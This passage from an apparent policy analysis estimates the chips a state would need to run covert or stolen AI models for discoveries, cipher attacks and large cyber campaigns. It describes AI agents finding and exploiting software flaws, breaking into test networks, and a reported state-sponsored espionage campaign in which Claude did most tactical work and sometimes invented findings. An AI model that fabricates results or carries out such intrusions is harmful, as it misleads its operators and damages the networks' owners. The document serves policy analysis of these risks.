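Much of the rest goes to research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The remaining money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending.

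A state that had to work out for itself how to build the model might therefore need four to ten times as many chips as the final run requires. In the worked example, that means roughly 140,000 to 330,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 32,000. All of those chips could then run copies of the finished model, so Karnofsky and Amodei's argument is strongest for a state that does its own research. A state that learns the methods from published papers, former employees or another company's model can skip much of this work and would finish with fewer chips.

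Companies also keep using many of their chips for R&D after they release a model:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

The dollar figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on press reports for Anthropic and on stock-market filings for the Chinese companies. In its own filing, Anthropic reported compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

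If long reasoning were becoming dominant, as in Ord's scenario, the inference share should grow. OpenAI's grew between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025. Neither change is strong evidence for or against that scenario, because the share also depends on how many customers a company has.

A covert program has no customers and could use all its chips to run the model. But if the state also wants a better model next year, it has to split the chips between running the current model and developing the next one, as companies do.

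### Reinforcement learning is mostly running the model

R&D and inference overlap heavily, though company accounts list them separately. In reinforcement learning, the model uses ordinary inference to attempt a task many times, such as writing a program. A grader scores each attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

When a model is trained on its own attempts, running it to write those attempts can take up most of the chips' time. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every attempt. But chips that write text spend most of their time waiting for memory. If they reach 5% of their top speed when writing and 30% when learning, writing takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time and learning takes 6 ÷ 0.3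 = 20, so the chips spend two-thirds of their time running the model. The share is higher if the developer discards some attempts.

Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming that chips reach only 5 to 20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning overall, and their appendix uses a range of 1 to 10%. At 10%, a medium fleet of H100s could carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning a year. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. If a training budget of 10²⁶ operations were split the same way, the fleet could do the reinforcement learning in under two years.

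Chips that a state hides to run a model can also improve it. A state that has stolen a general model could have thousands of copies practice breaking into test networks, keep the successful attempts and train on them. The copies can work at separate sites, since they only need to send back their attempts and receive new weights from time to time. The training step needs chips that are more closely linked, but fewer of them.

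How much a state would gain is less certain. Ord observed in October 2025 that Grok 4's heavy reinforcement learning did not seem to have improved it much, and suspected that the method is extremely inefficient for frontier models. But he also describes a way for developers to use compute on long reasoning once, during training, instead of every time they use the model.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In each round, two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other and called on the model thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search, so that it played better without searching, and repeated the process. A state could do the same with mathematics or code, where a computer can check the answers. Training would need a lot of inference, but each copy would need less afterwards,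 which would undo part of the loss Ord predicts. The method is harder to apply to subjects where checking an answer is difficult.

### Which input runs out first

Karnofsky and Amodei's argument doesn't apply to a state that steals a model or adapts a permitted one, since such a state may own very few chips. Further training on a billion tokens, or about 10,000 books, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. Sixteen H100s could do that in less than a day. To fit the training into the chips' memory, the state would have to train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. If training this way is enough to produce the forbidden ability, training is not an obstacle.

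The table assumes that the state wants many copies working at once.

| How the state gets its model | Chips it needs to get it | What binds |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it in secret and does its own research | Roughly 140,000 to 330,000 H100s for 100 days | Training compute, until the model is finished. The same chips can then run tens of thousands of agents. |
| Trains it in secret with known methods | 32,000 H100s for 100 days, or 10,000 for most of a year | Training compute at first, then inference. The smaller fleet runs about 2,000 agents. |
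| Steals it | None | Inference, from the first day |
| Adapts a permitted model with a little further training | As few as 16 | Inference, if the adapted model is good enough. Otherwise the quality of the model. |
| Adapts a permitted model with heavy reinforcement learning | Thousands | Inference, both for the practice and for later use |
| Relies on long reasoning, with a model from any of these routes | The same as for that route | Inference, most severely. A hundredfold increase per task leaves 1% of the output. |

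## What can a state gain from only a few running copies?

A state that wants many copies working at once will usually not have enough chips, but it needs some results only once. If a model finds a software flaw, a way to break a cipher, a better missile design, a better training algorithm or a plan for a war, the state can reuse the result without running the model on that problem again. Services such as translating intercepted calls, by contrast, become more valuable with every copy that runs.

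### Discoveries and services

Suppose a state runs n standard agents for d days, and each agent writes 3 million tokens a day. If a discovery takes W tokens to find and is worth V, then

gain from the discovery = V if 3 million × n × d ≥ W, and otherwise 0.

If one agent's work for a day is worth s, then

gain from the service = s × n × d.

A state's gain from the service keeps rising as it runs more agents, while its gain from the discovery rises once, at a certain number of agents, and then stays flat.

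Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a real value for W. Anthropic's researchers had a model called Claude Mythos Preview look for attacks on AES, a widely used cipher. The version they chose scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It wrote about a billion tokens in roughly a week, about as many as 50 standard agents would write in that time.

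That attack is still far too slow to use, and it does not work on the full cipher. But suppose a usable attack on some other cipher took the same effort. A state with the small fleet and a state with the medium fleet would both end up with it, but at different speeds. On the pessimistic estimates for old chips and a demanding model, the small fleet runs one or two agents and the medium fleet about 1,000. A single agent would take 11 months to write a billion tokens. A thousand agents could write them in eight hours, though the search would take longer because later ideas build on earlier ones.

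Suppose both states use the model to summarize intercepted messages, at 1,000 tokens a summary. One agent summarizes 3,000 messages a day and the medium fleet summarizes 3 million, so the state with the small fleet never catches up.

### What AI proofs cost in 2026

Mathematics has more public evidence than any other field on how much compute a discovery takes. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Another result is a proof that L = BPL, which means that making random choices doesn't let a computer with very little memory solve any additional problems.

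According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

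The announcement gives no separate figures for Unique Games or L = BPL, and an average can include some cases that took very large amounts of compute. The release also contains a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get that result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

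Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a full proof of the hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Anthropic does not appear to have published an inference budget for the proof. If each line is ten tokens, which is a guess, writing out the final file alone would take 170 million tokens, or about two months for one standard agent, and finding the proof must have taken more.

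Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work took 31 million output tokens.

The largest published budget is for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI as reporting that its agents reached a solution in about 88 hours and used roughly 130 billion output tokens. That is the pace of nearly 12,000 standard agents. Across all the problems in the same effort, OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens. Willison prices those tokens at $15 million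 at OpenAI's public rates for GPT-6 Astra.

The table divides these budgets by the output of one agent and of 1,000 agents. It assumes the work splits perfectly, so the shortest times are unrealistic. It also includes the effort of putting a known proof into checkable form.

| Work | Output tokens | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result in OpenAI's October release | 1 to 20 million | 8 hours to a week | Under 10 minutes |
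| Partial result on the zeros | 31 million | 10 days | 15 minutes |
| Attack on seven-round AES | 1 billion | 11 months | 8 hours |
| Checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | 5.5 years | 2 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 120 years | 6 weeks |
| All problems in the Navier–Stokes effort | 300 billion | 270 years | Over 3 months |

A closet of chips would be enough for most of the October results, if the model fit in their memory. The small fleet could not have attempted Navier–Stokes in any useful time, but the medium fleet could have, even with old chips that sit idle half the time. Inference compute therefore only weakly limits the discoveries a state can make.

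The table covers only price, not usefulness. A proof in pure mathematics may have no military value. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas.

### Spending everything on one problem

These budgets are also for some of the best models in the world, and a covert model may be worse. Ord gives a reason this might matter less for discoveries than for services. Training a bigger model increases the computation needed for every answer, even easy ones. With inference scaling, the user chooses which tasks get extra computation, and might use 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. More models can then reach the necessary level on a few chosen tasks. The same holds for chemical and biological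 weapons, where a few good answers could do great harm.

If a weaker model needed 1,000 times as many tokens as the average October result, it would have to write between 1 billion and 20 billion tokens. This would take 1,000 agents a week at most, and a single agent between 11 months and 18 years. A medium fleet could therefore compensate for a much weaker model on one problem, but not across a whole government's work.

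Generating more ideas helps a model little if it can't tell which ones are good. Ord expects inference scaling to help most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and where the task would take a person a long time.

### Broken ciphers

Cryptography fits Ord's conditions well, and a cryptographic result can be worth a great deal to a state. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

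The companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement contains no figure for inference, so the best public guide is still what Anthropic reported in July. Besides the AES attack, Mythos found a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for those newer standards. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos found the flaw in 60 hours, with an operator who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the flaw reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

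Anthropic estimates that each of the two attacks cost roughly $100,000. The AES attack used a billion output tokens, so the HAWK attack probably used a similar number. If the December findings each cost ten times as much, the medium fleet could still generate as many tokens as either one required in under four days of continuous output. The factor of ten is a guess, and the true figure could be far higher.

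### Strategic advice

Developing a war plan or a negotiating position also takes few copies of the model, because leaders make a limited number of big decisions. If a government asked ten strategic questions a day and the model wrote 3 million tokens on each, ten standard agents could answer them all.

It is harder to tell whether the advice would be any good. Forecasting contests are the nearest public test, because entrants commit to probabilities before the events happen. In 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters in contests on the site Metaculus. But a government can already hire good human forecasters, so a model that matches them mainly adds speed and secrecy. The contests also leave out the hardest part of strategy, which is dealing with an opponent who changes plans in response.

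Advice is also hard to check. Williams recounts that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed, but that doesn't show they were bad at their job, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A head of government who receives one war plan from a secret model would find it even harder to judge, with no series of past plans to go by. By Ord's reasoning, longer computation should also help less with such advice than with proofs.

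### Paying for the failures

Published budgets mostly describe successes. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from an early version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt but failed to solve. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

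If each attempt costs c tokens and succeeds with probability p, then

expected tokens per success = c ÷ p.

For the October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of 9%. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, each result took about 11 times the published average, or 11 million to 215 million tokens. A single agent would need four days to ten weeks to generate that many. OpenAI describes only 63% of the results as complete solutions, and counting only those raises the number of tokens per result by more than half.

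A state with a particular target faces worse odds than this. OpenAI could count a success on any of the 4,000 problems, while a spy agency needs to break the specific cipher its rival uses. At 20 million tokens an attempt and one success in 1,000, the agency should expect to use 20 billion tokens, which the medium fleet could process in a week. But the cipher may have no weakness, in which case p is zero and more chips won't help. The agency can't tell that case from bad luck, so it may run its hidden chips for months without finding anything.

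Failed attempts can also use little compute. In the work on the zeros, Claude began with 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Thirty of them tried and failed to develop new ideas, and two produced the ideas that mattered. The 31 million tokens covered all of this work, including the failures.

### Checking the result and using it

A state also needs to know that its discovery is real. Mythos took one week to find the AES attack, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month confirming it was correct. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. By October 10, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

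Computers can do much of the checking, but this uses inference compute. Anthropic had a team of agents translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens, six times as many as it took to discover the AES attack. For Navier–Stokes, the Lean version took only 17 hours on top of the 88 hours spent on the search.

Attacks on the ciphers most worth breaking are the easiest to check. The state can test a practical attack by encrypting a message with its own key and seeing whether the attack recovers that key. Anthropic did this with a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, and recovered the key on a desktop computer.

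An engineering design is much harder to verify this way. A model can simulate a missile, but engineers still have to build it, test it and fix whatever the simulation got wrong. The main limit is then the test range or the factory. Even a mathematical result needs people who can apply it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data" that groups of experts have to turn into understanding, but a covert program can show its results to very few experts.

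### How long the secret lasts

A discovery stops paying once the other side learns of it or makes it useless. If it is worth u a day while it works, then

V = u × (days from discovery until it stops working).

The December findings show how short that period may be. Two companies independently found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, so a state that had also found them would not have been alone for long. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the US National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades on December 2 and that eight large technology companies backed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own upgrades, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. A state with a working attack could still read traffic it had already recorded, but it would lose access to new messages as users upgraded.

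A rumor that a problem has been solved can be enough to prompt a rival to start work on it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI had its own solution four days after it started. A government that heard that a rival had broken some cipher could likewise use many more running copies to attack it, even if it knew nothing about the rival's method.

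This makes inference compute a partial limit again, because a small fleet takes longer to find an attack. Suppose an attack takes a billion tokens to find and the rest of the world will discover it in a year. A state with 1,000 agents could find it within days or weeks and use it for most of the year, while a state with one agent would need 11 months and have one month left to use it. If the rest of the world took only ten months, the state with one agent could use the attack only on traffic it had already recorded.

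## How much inference does a state-scale cyber campaign need?

In a cyber campaign, attackers find flaws in software and turn some of them into working attacks. A state has to do this work only once for each flaw, while it has to keep running the AI agents that break into networks, stay there for months and sort what they steal. One flaw in a widely used program can give access to many networks, but every network has its own layout, users and defenses, so the agents have to work on each one separately.

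### Finding flaws

Searching software for flaws was already cheap in August 2025, when the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Automated systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real code, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in total, but only $82,000 of it on language models. The rest paid for other computing, probably mostly on ordinary servers, which an agreement on AI chips would not restrict. By March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

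Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon went well beyond this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program many video services rely on, cost about $10,000.

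The AES attack gives a rough way to convert these costs into agent-days, because the same model wrote a billion tokens for about $100,000. At that rate, $300 buys one day of a standard agent, so the $20,000 OpenBSD search took about 67 agent-days. One agent would need about two months to do it, and 1,000 agents would need less than two hours. The rate is approximate because the amount of code a model reads for each token it writes may vary between searches. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for a later model in the series. At that price, $20,000 would buy only two and a half times as many tokens as at the AES rate, even if all of it went on output.

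A state might want to search many programs. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and if each had cost as much to scan as OpenBSD, the total would have been $20 million, or 67,000 agent-days. The medium fleet could do that in about two months even on the pessimistic estimate of 1,000 agents, which assumes old chips, a very demanding model and idle time. The small fleet, with one agent, would need 180 years, so it would have to choose its programs carefully.

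### Turning a flaw into an attack

Most flaws are useless to an attacker until someone works out how to exploit them, and the quality of the model has mattered more for this step than the number of copies. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Carlini and colleagues report that it produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. If the number of attempts was similar, a state with the older model would need about 90 times as many attempts for each success.

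Extra computation can make up part of the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested models on hacking exercises with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost $10 on average and never more than $60.

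Later models gained more from large token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, let leading models complete tasks about seven times as long with 80% reliability. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a human expert would take, rose from about two hours to 14. AISI also found that a successful run used at least millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A state that has too few chips to allow many tokens per attempt will therefore fail first at the longest tasks.

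### Breaking into networks

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. One of its simulated corporate networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten.

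The 100 million tokens AISI counts in a run include everything the model processes, even text it rereads at every step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is less than a dollar per million tokens, far below the price of newly written text from a leading model. SemiAnalysis found that coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. If the same ratio holds here, the model writes about 330,000 tokens in a full run. A standard agent can write that many in less than three hours, whereas writing 100 million would take it about a month.

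These networks are easier to attack than real ones because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. There is less evidence from actual attacks, but it is more relevant.

The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's account contains no total for tokens or dollars, but it does give times for two typical jobs:

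| Job | Agents' time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in and using it | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

That adds up to 3 to 10 agent-hours per victim. A standard agent could probably do the work faster, because these agents spent part of the time waiting for other software. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

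Within a year this way of working had spread to criminals and lone hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian state operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and stole the data of roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of the intrusions involved a Mythos-class model. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how they coordinated their agents rather than for their technical skill.

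### Sorting what was stolen

The Russian operator used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. That averages at least 10 gigabytes per organization across 20 organizations. If all of it were plain text at four bytes per token, the average would be at least 2.5 billion tokens per organization.

A standard agent with medium prompts reads about 75 million tokens a day, 25 for each one it writes. At that rate, reading everything from one organization would take 33 days, far longer than breaking in. But much of the data will be images, duplicates and program files, and ordinary search software can discard most of the rest before the model reads it. If the model reads only 1% of the data, the reading takes eight hours. An intelligence service with few chips can filter out more, but it risks missing documents whose importance only a careful reader would notice.

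### An estimate for 1,000 and 100,000 targets

If each attempt to enter a network takes 10 agent-hours, the top of Anthropic's range, and one in six succeeds, each successful entry takes an average of 60 agent-hours, or two and a half agent-days. One in six was the success rate in the 2025 campaign if "a handful" means five. The table compares the time per successful entry with the other one-off jobs, using the pessimistic figures for all three fleets.

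| Job | Agent-days | Small fleet (1 agent) | Medium fleet (1,000) | Large fleet (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search one program for flaws | 67 | 2 months | Under 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Search 1,000 programs | 67,000 | 180 years | 2 months | Under 2 days |
| Enter 1,000 networks | 2,500 | 7 years | 3 days | About an hour |
| Enter 100,000 networks | 250,000 | 700 years | 8 months | 5 days |
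| Read 10 gigabytes from each of 1,000 networks | 33,000 | 90 years | A month | 16 hours |
| Read 10 gigabytes from each of 100,000 networks | 3.3 million | 9,000 years | 9 years | 2 months |

As before, the shortest times assume that the work splits perfectly.

Staying inside the networks is a continuing service, so the useful figure is the number of agents the state has to keep running:

agents needed = networks × agent-hours per network per day ÷ 24.

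No published figure exists for how many hours a day an agent would need to work on each compromised network. It might need one hour a day to check that access still works and collect new material from a network it is quietly monitoring, but it might have to work around the clock where defenders are hunting the intruder.

| Networks held | Agents at 1 hour a day | Agents around the clock |
|---|---|---|
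| 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,200 | 100,000 |

On the pessimistic figures, the small fleet could keep up with a few dozen quiet networks at most. The medium fleet could hold 1,000 networks even if each needed constant attention, but not 100,000 networks that each needed an hour a day. The large fleet could easily hold 100,000 at an hour a day, but it couldn't run a dedicated agent for each.

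Better chips and a smaller model change the results a great deal. Two servers' worth of new chips could run about 170 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, enough to enter 1,000 networks in about two weeks and keep all of them under light watch. With new chips, the medium fleet would have 200,000 agents, enough for every case in both tables except reading all the data from 100,000 networks, which would take over two weeks.

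A state could also use its covert model only for finding flaws and writing attacks, which take little computing, and give the routine work to a smaller model that anyone can download. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's report managed without a Mythos-class model, and AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. By Li and Bye's figures, the same chips can run at least 11 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of a top model. That would raise the pessimistic estimate for the medium fleet from 1,000 agents to about 11,000, enough to hold 100,000 networks with an hour of agent time a day on each. But DeepSeek V4 Pro may not be good enough, since it did worse than an older Claude model on AISI's simulated network.

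### Is a small fleet enough?

Someone who thinks inference hardly limits a cyber campaign could argue that finding vulnerabilities costs little. A few tens of thousands of dollars was enough to find serious flaws in some of the most heavily tested software in the world, and a state needs only a few good ones. A campaign also doesn't necessarily need more agents to reach more victims, since the criminals who took data from about 200 organizations had to break into only one company.

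A state may not have to find software flaws itself. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that American success at finding flaws could give adversaries many new intrusion tools, because attackers can learn from a published patch and strike those who are slow to install it. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news article on the company's threat research, reports that attackers increasingly use AI to do this. The patches are public, so a covert model would mainly make such attacks faster.

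This argument works well for a campaign against a few important targets, but the small fleet is poorly suited to anything larger unless its chips are new and its model is relatively small. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which imagines how Beijing might handle a Mythos-class model, assumes that such a model would have well over a trillion parameters and need racks of chips. Sixteen old H100s might be unable to load a model that large.

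The record of attacks also suggests that difficulty finding flaws doesn't hold most attackers back. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

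Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains that VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited, 495 in the first half of the year, by the number newly recorded. Many of the exploited flaws date from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a new one. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide the two counts, because the number of records has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organizations issue them.

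The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it has risen more slowly than the number of recorded ones. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year, while new records rose 45%. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% year on year, while recorded flaws rose 105%. Google's count rose faster, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025. If a shortage of flaws had been the main obstacle for attackers, exploitation would probably have risen more than any of these counts show. But exploitation is often discovered months or years later, and a careful state would try to hide its best attacks.

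### Operators and access

The number of human operators could plausibly limit a large campaign, though less during the break-ins than in the months that follow. At the top of Anthropic's ranges, an operator spends 10 minutes on each attempt to get in and 20 minutes on each successful theft. At six attempts for each success, entering 1,000 networks and stealing from each would take about 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Doing the same to 100,000 networks would take 75 people a year.

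If an operator spends ten minutes a day on each network, 1,000 networks need 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 100,000 need about 2,100. Many governments could find 21 trustworthy operators, but it is much harder to keep 2,100 people quiet about a model that the state has promised not to possess, since any of them could defect. ChinaTalk also describes personnel as a difficulty for a secret Chinese program, though it focuses on the small number of top AI researchers.

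The state could let its agents act without approval. It would then need fewer people, but the agents would make more mistakes, any one of which could reveal the whole campaign. The criminals in Anthropic's report took that risk more readily than a government hiding a treaty violation would. As models become more reliable, the size of a campaign will depend less on the number of operators and more on the number of running copies.

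Getting into the target networks is a separate problem. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual study found that software flaws were the most common way in, but accounted for only 31% of data breaches. A model that is very good at finding flaws does not by itself give a state a way into a network that is up to date and isolated from the internet. Lohn noted that most major intrusions have exploited poor basic security, such as default passwords, which defenders can fix without an advanced model. In April 2026 he called the danger that AI would greatly increase China's capacity for intrusion "more hypothetical than realized". The cases Anthropic published in September make that judgment look somewhat dated. In one, an attacker who broke into a single software supplier took data from thousands of its customers, though that is still far short of 100,000.

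### Defenders have more inference but fix flaws slowly

Defenders can run their models openly and on far more chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has 200 million H100e when an agreement begins. If defenders used 1% of them, they would have four times as many as the large hidden fleet and 200 times as many as the medium one. Defenders can also read their own source code, which an attacker often cannot.

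Project Glasswing is an early test of what defenders can do with this advantage. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to Mythos Preview before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws. Outside experts and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those that Mythos had rated serious, and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were in fact serious.

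Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger in September. Out of 26,153 findings, it listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 92% of the flaws as serious but maintainers rated only 51% as serious, so part of the backlog matters less than it seems.

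These figures cover open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Companies can fix their own code faster. Mozilla, for example, repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But users also have to install the patches. Verizon put the median time for this at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Tenable. The medium fleet could search hundreds of programs in 43 days.

A simple calculation shows why slow repairs matter so much. Suppose an attacker finds k flaws that would each open a target, and defenders have fixed a share f of all such flaws. If the two sides' discoveries are independent,

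chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works = 1 − fᵏ.

If defenders have fixed 90% of flaws, an attacker who knows one flaw has a 10% chance that it still works, and an attacker who knows ten has a 65% chance that at least one does. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance for the attacker with ten flaws falls to about 10%. Defenders' greater inference compute helps only to the extent that it raises the share of flaws fixed, and people's time for checking and installing patches currently limits that share more than chips do.

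The independence assumption probably favors the attacker too much. Similar models searching the same code tend to find the same flaws, and Garrity lists 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The stock of old flaws is also finite. Hinton reports that researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but warn that attackers may have it during the transition. Anthropic has since widened defenders' access to its newer models, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

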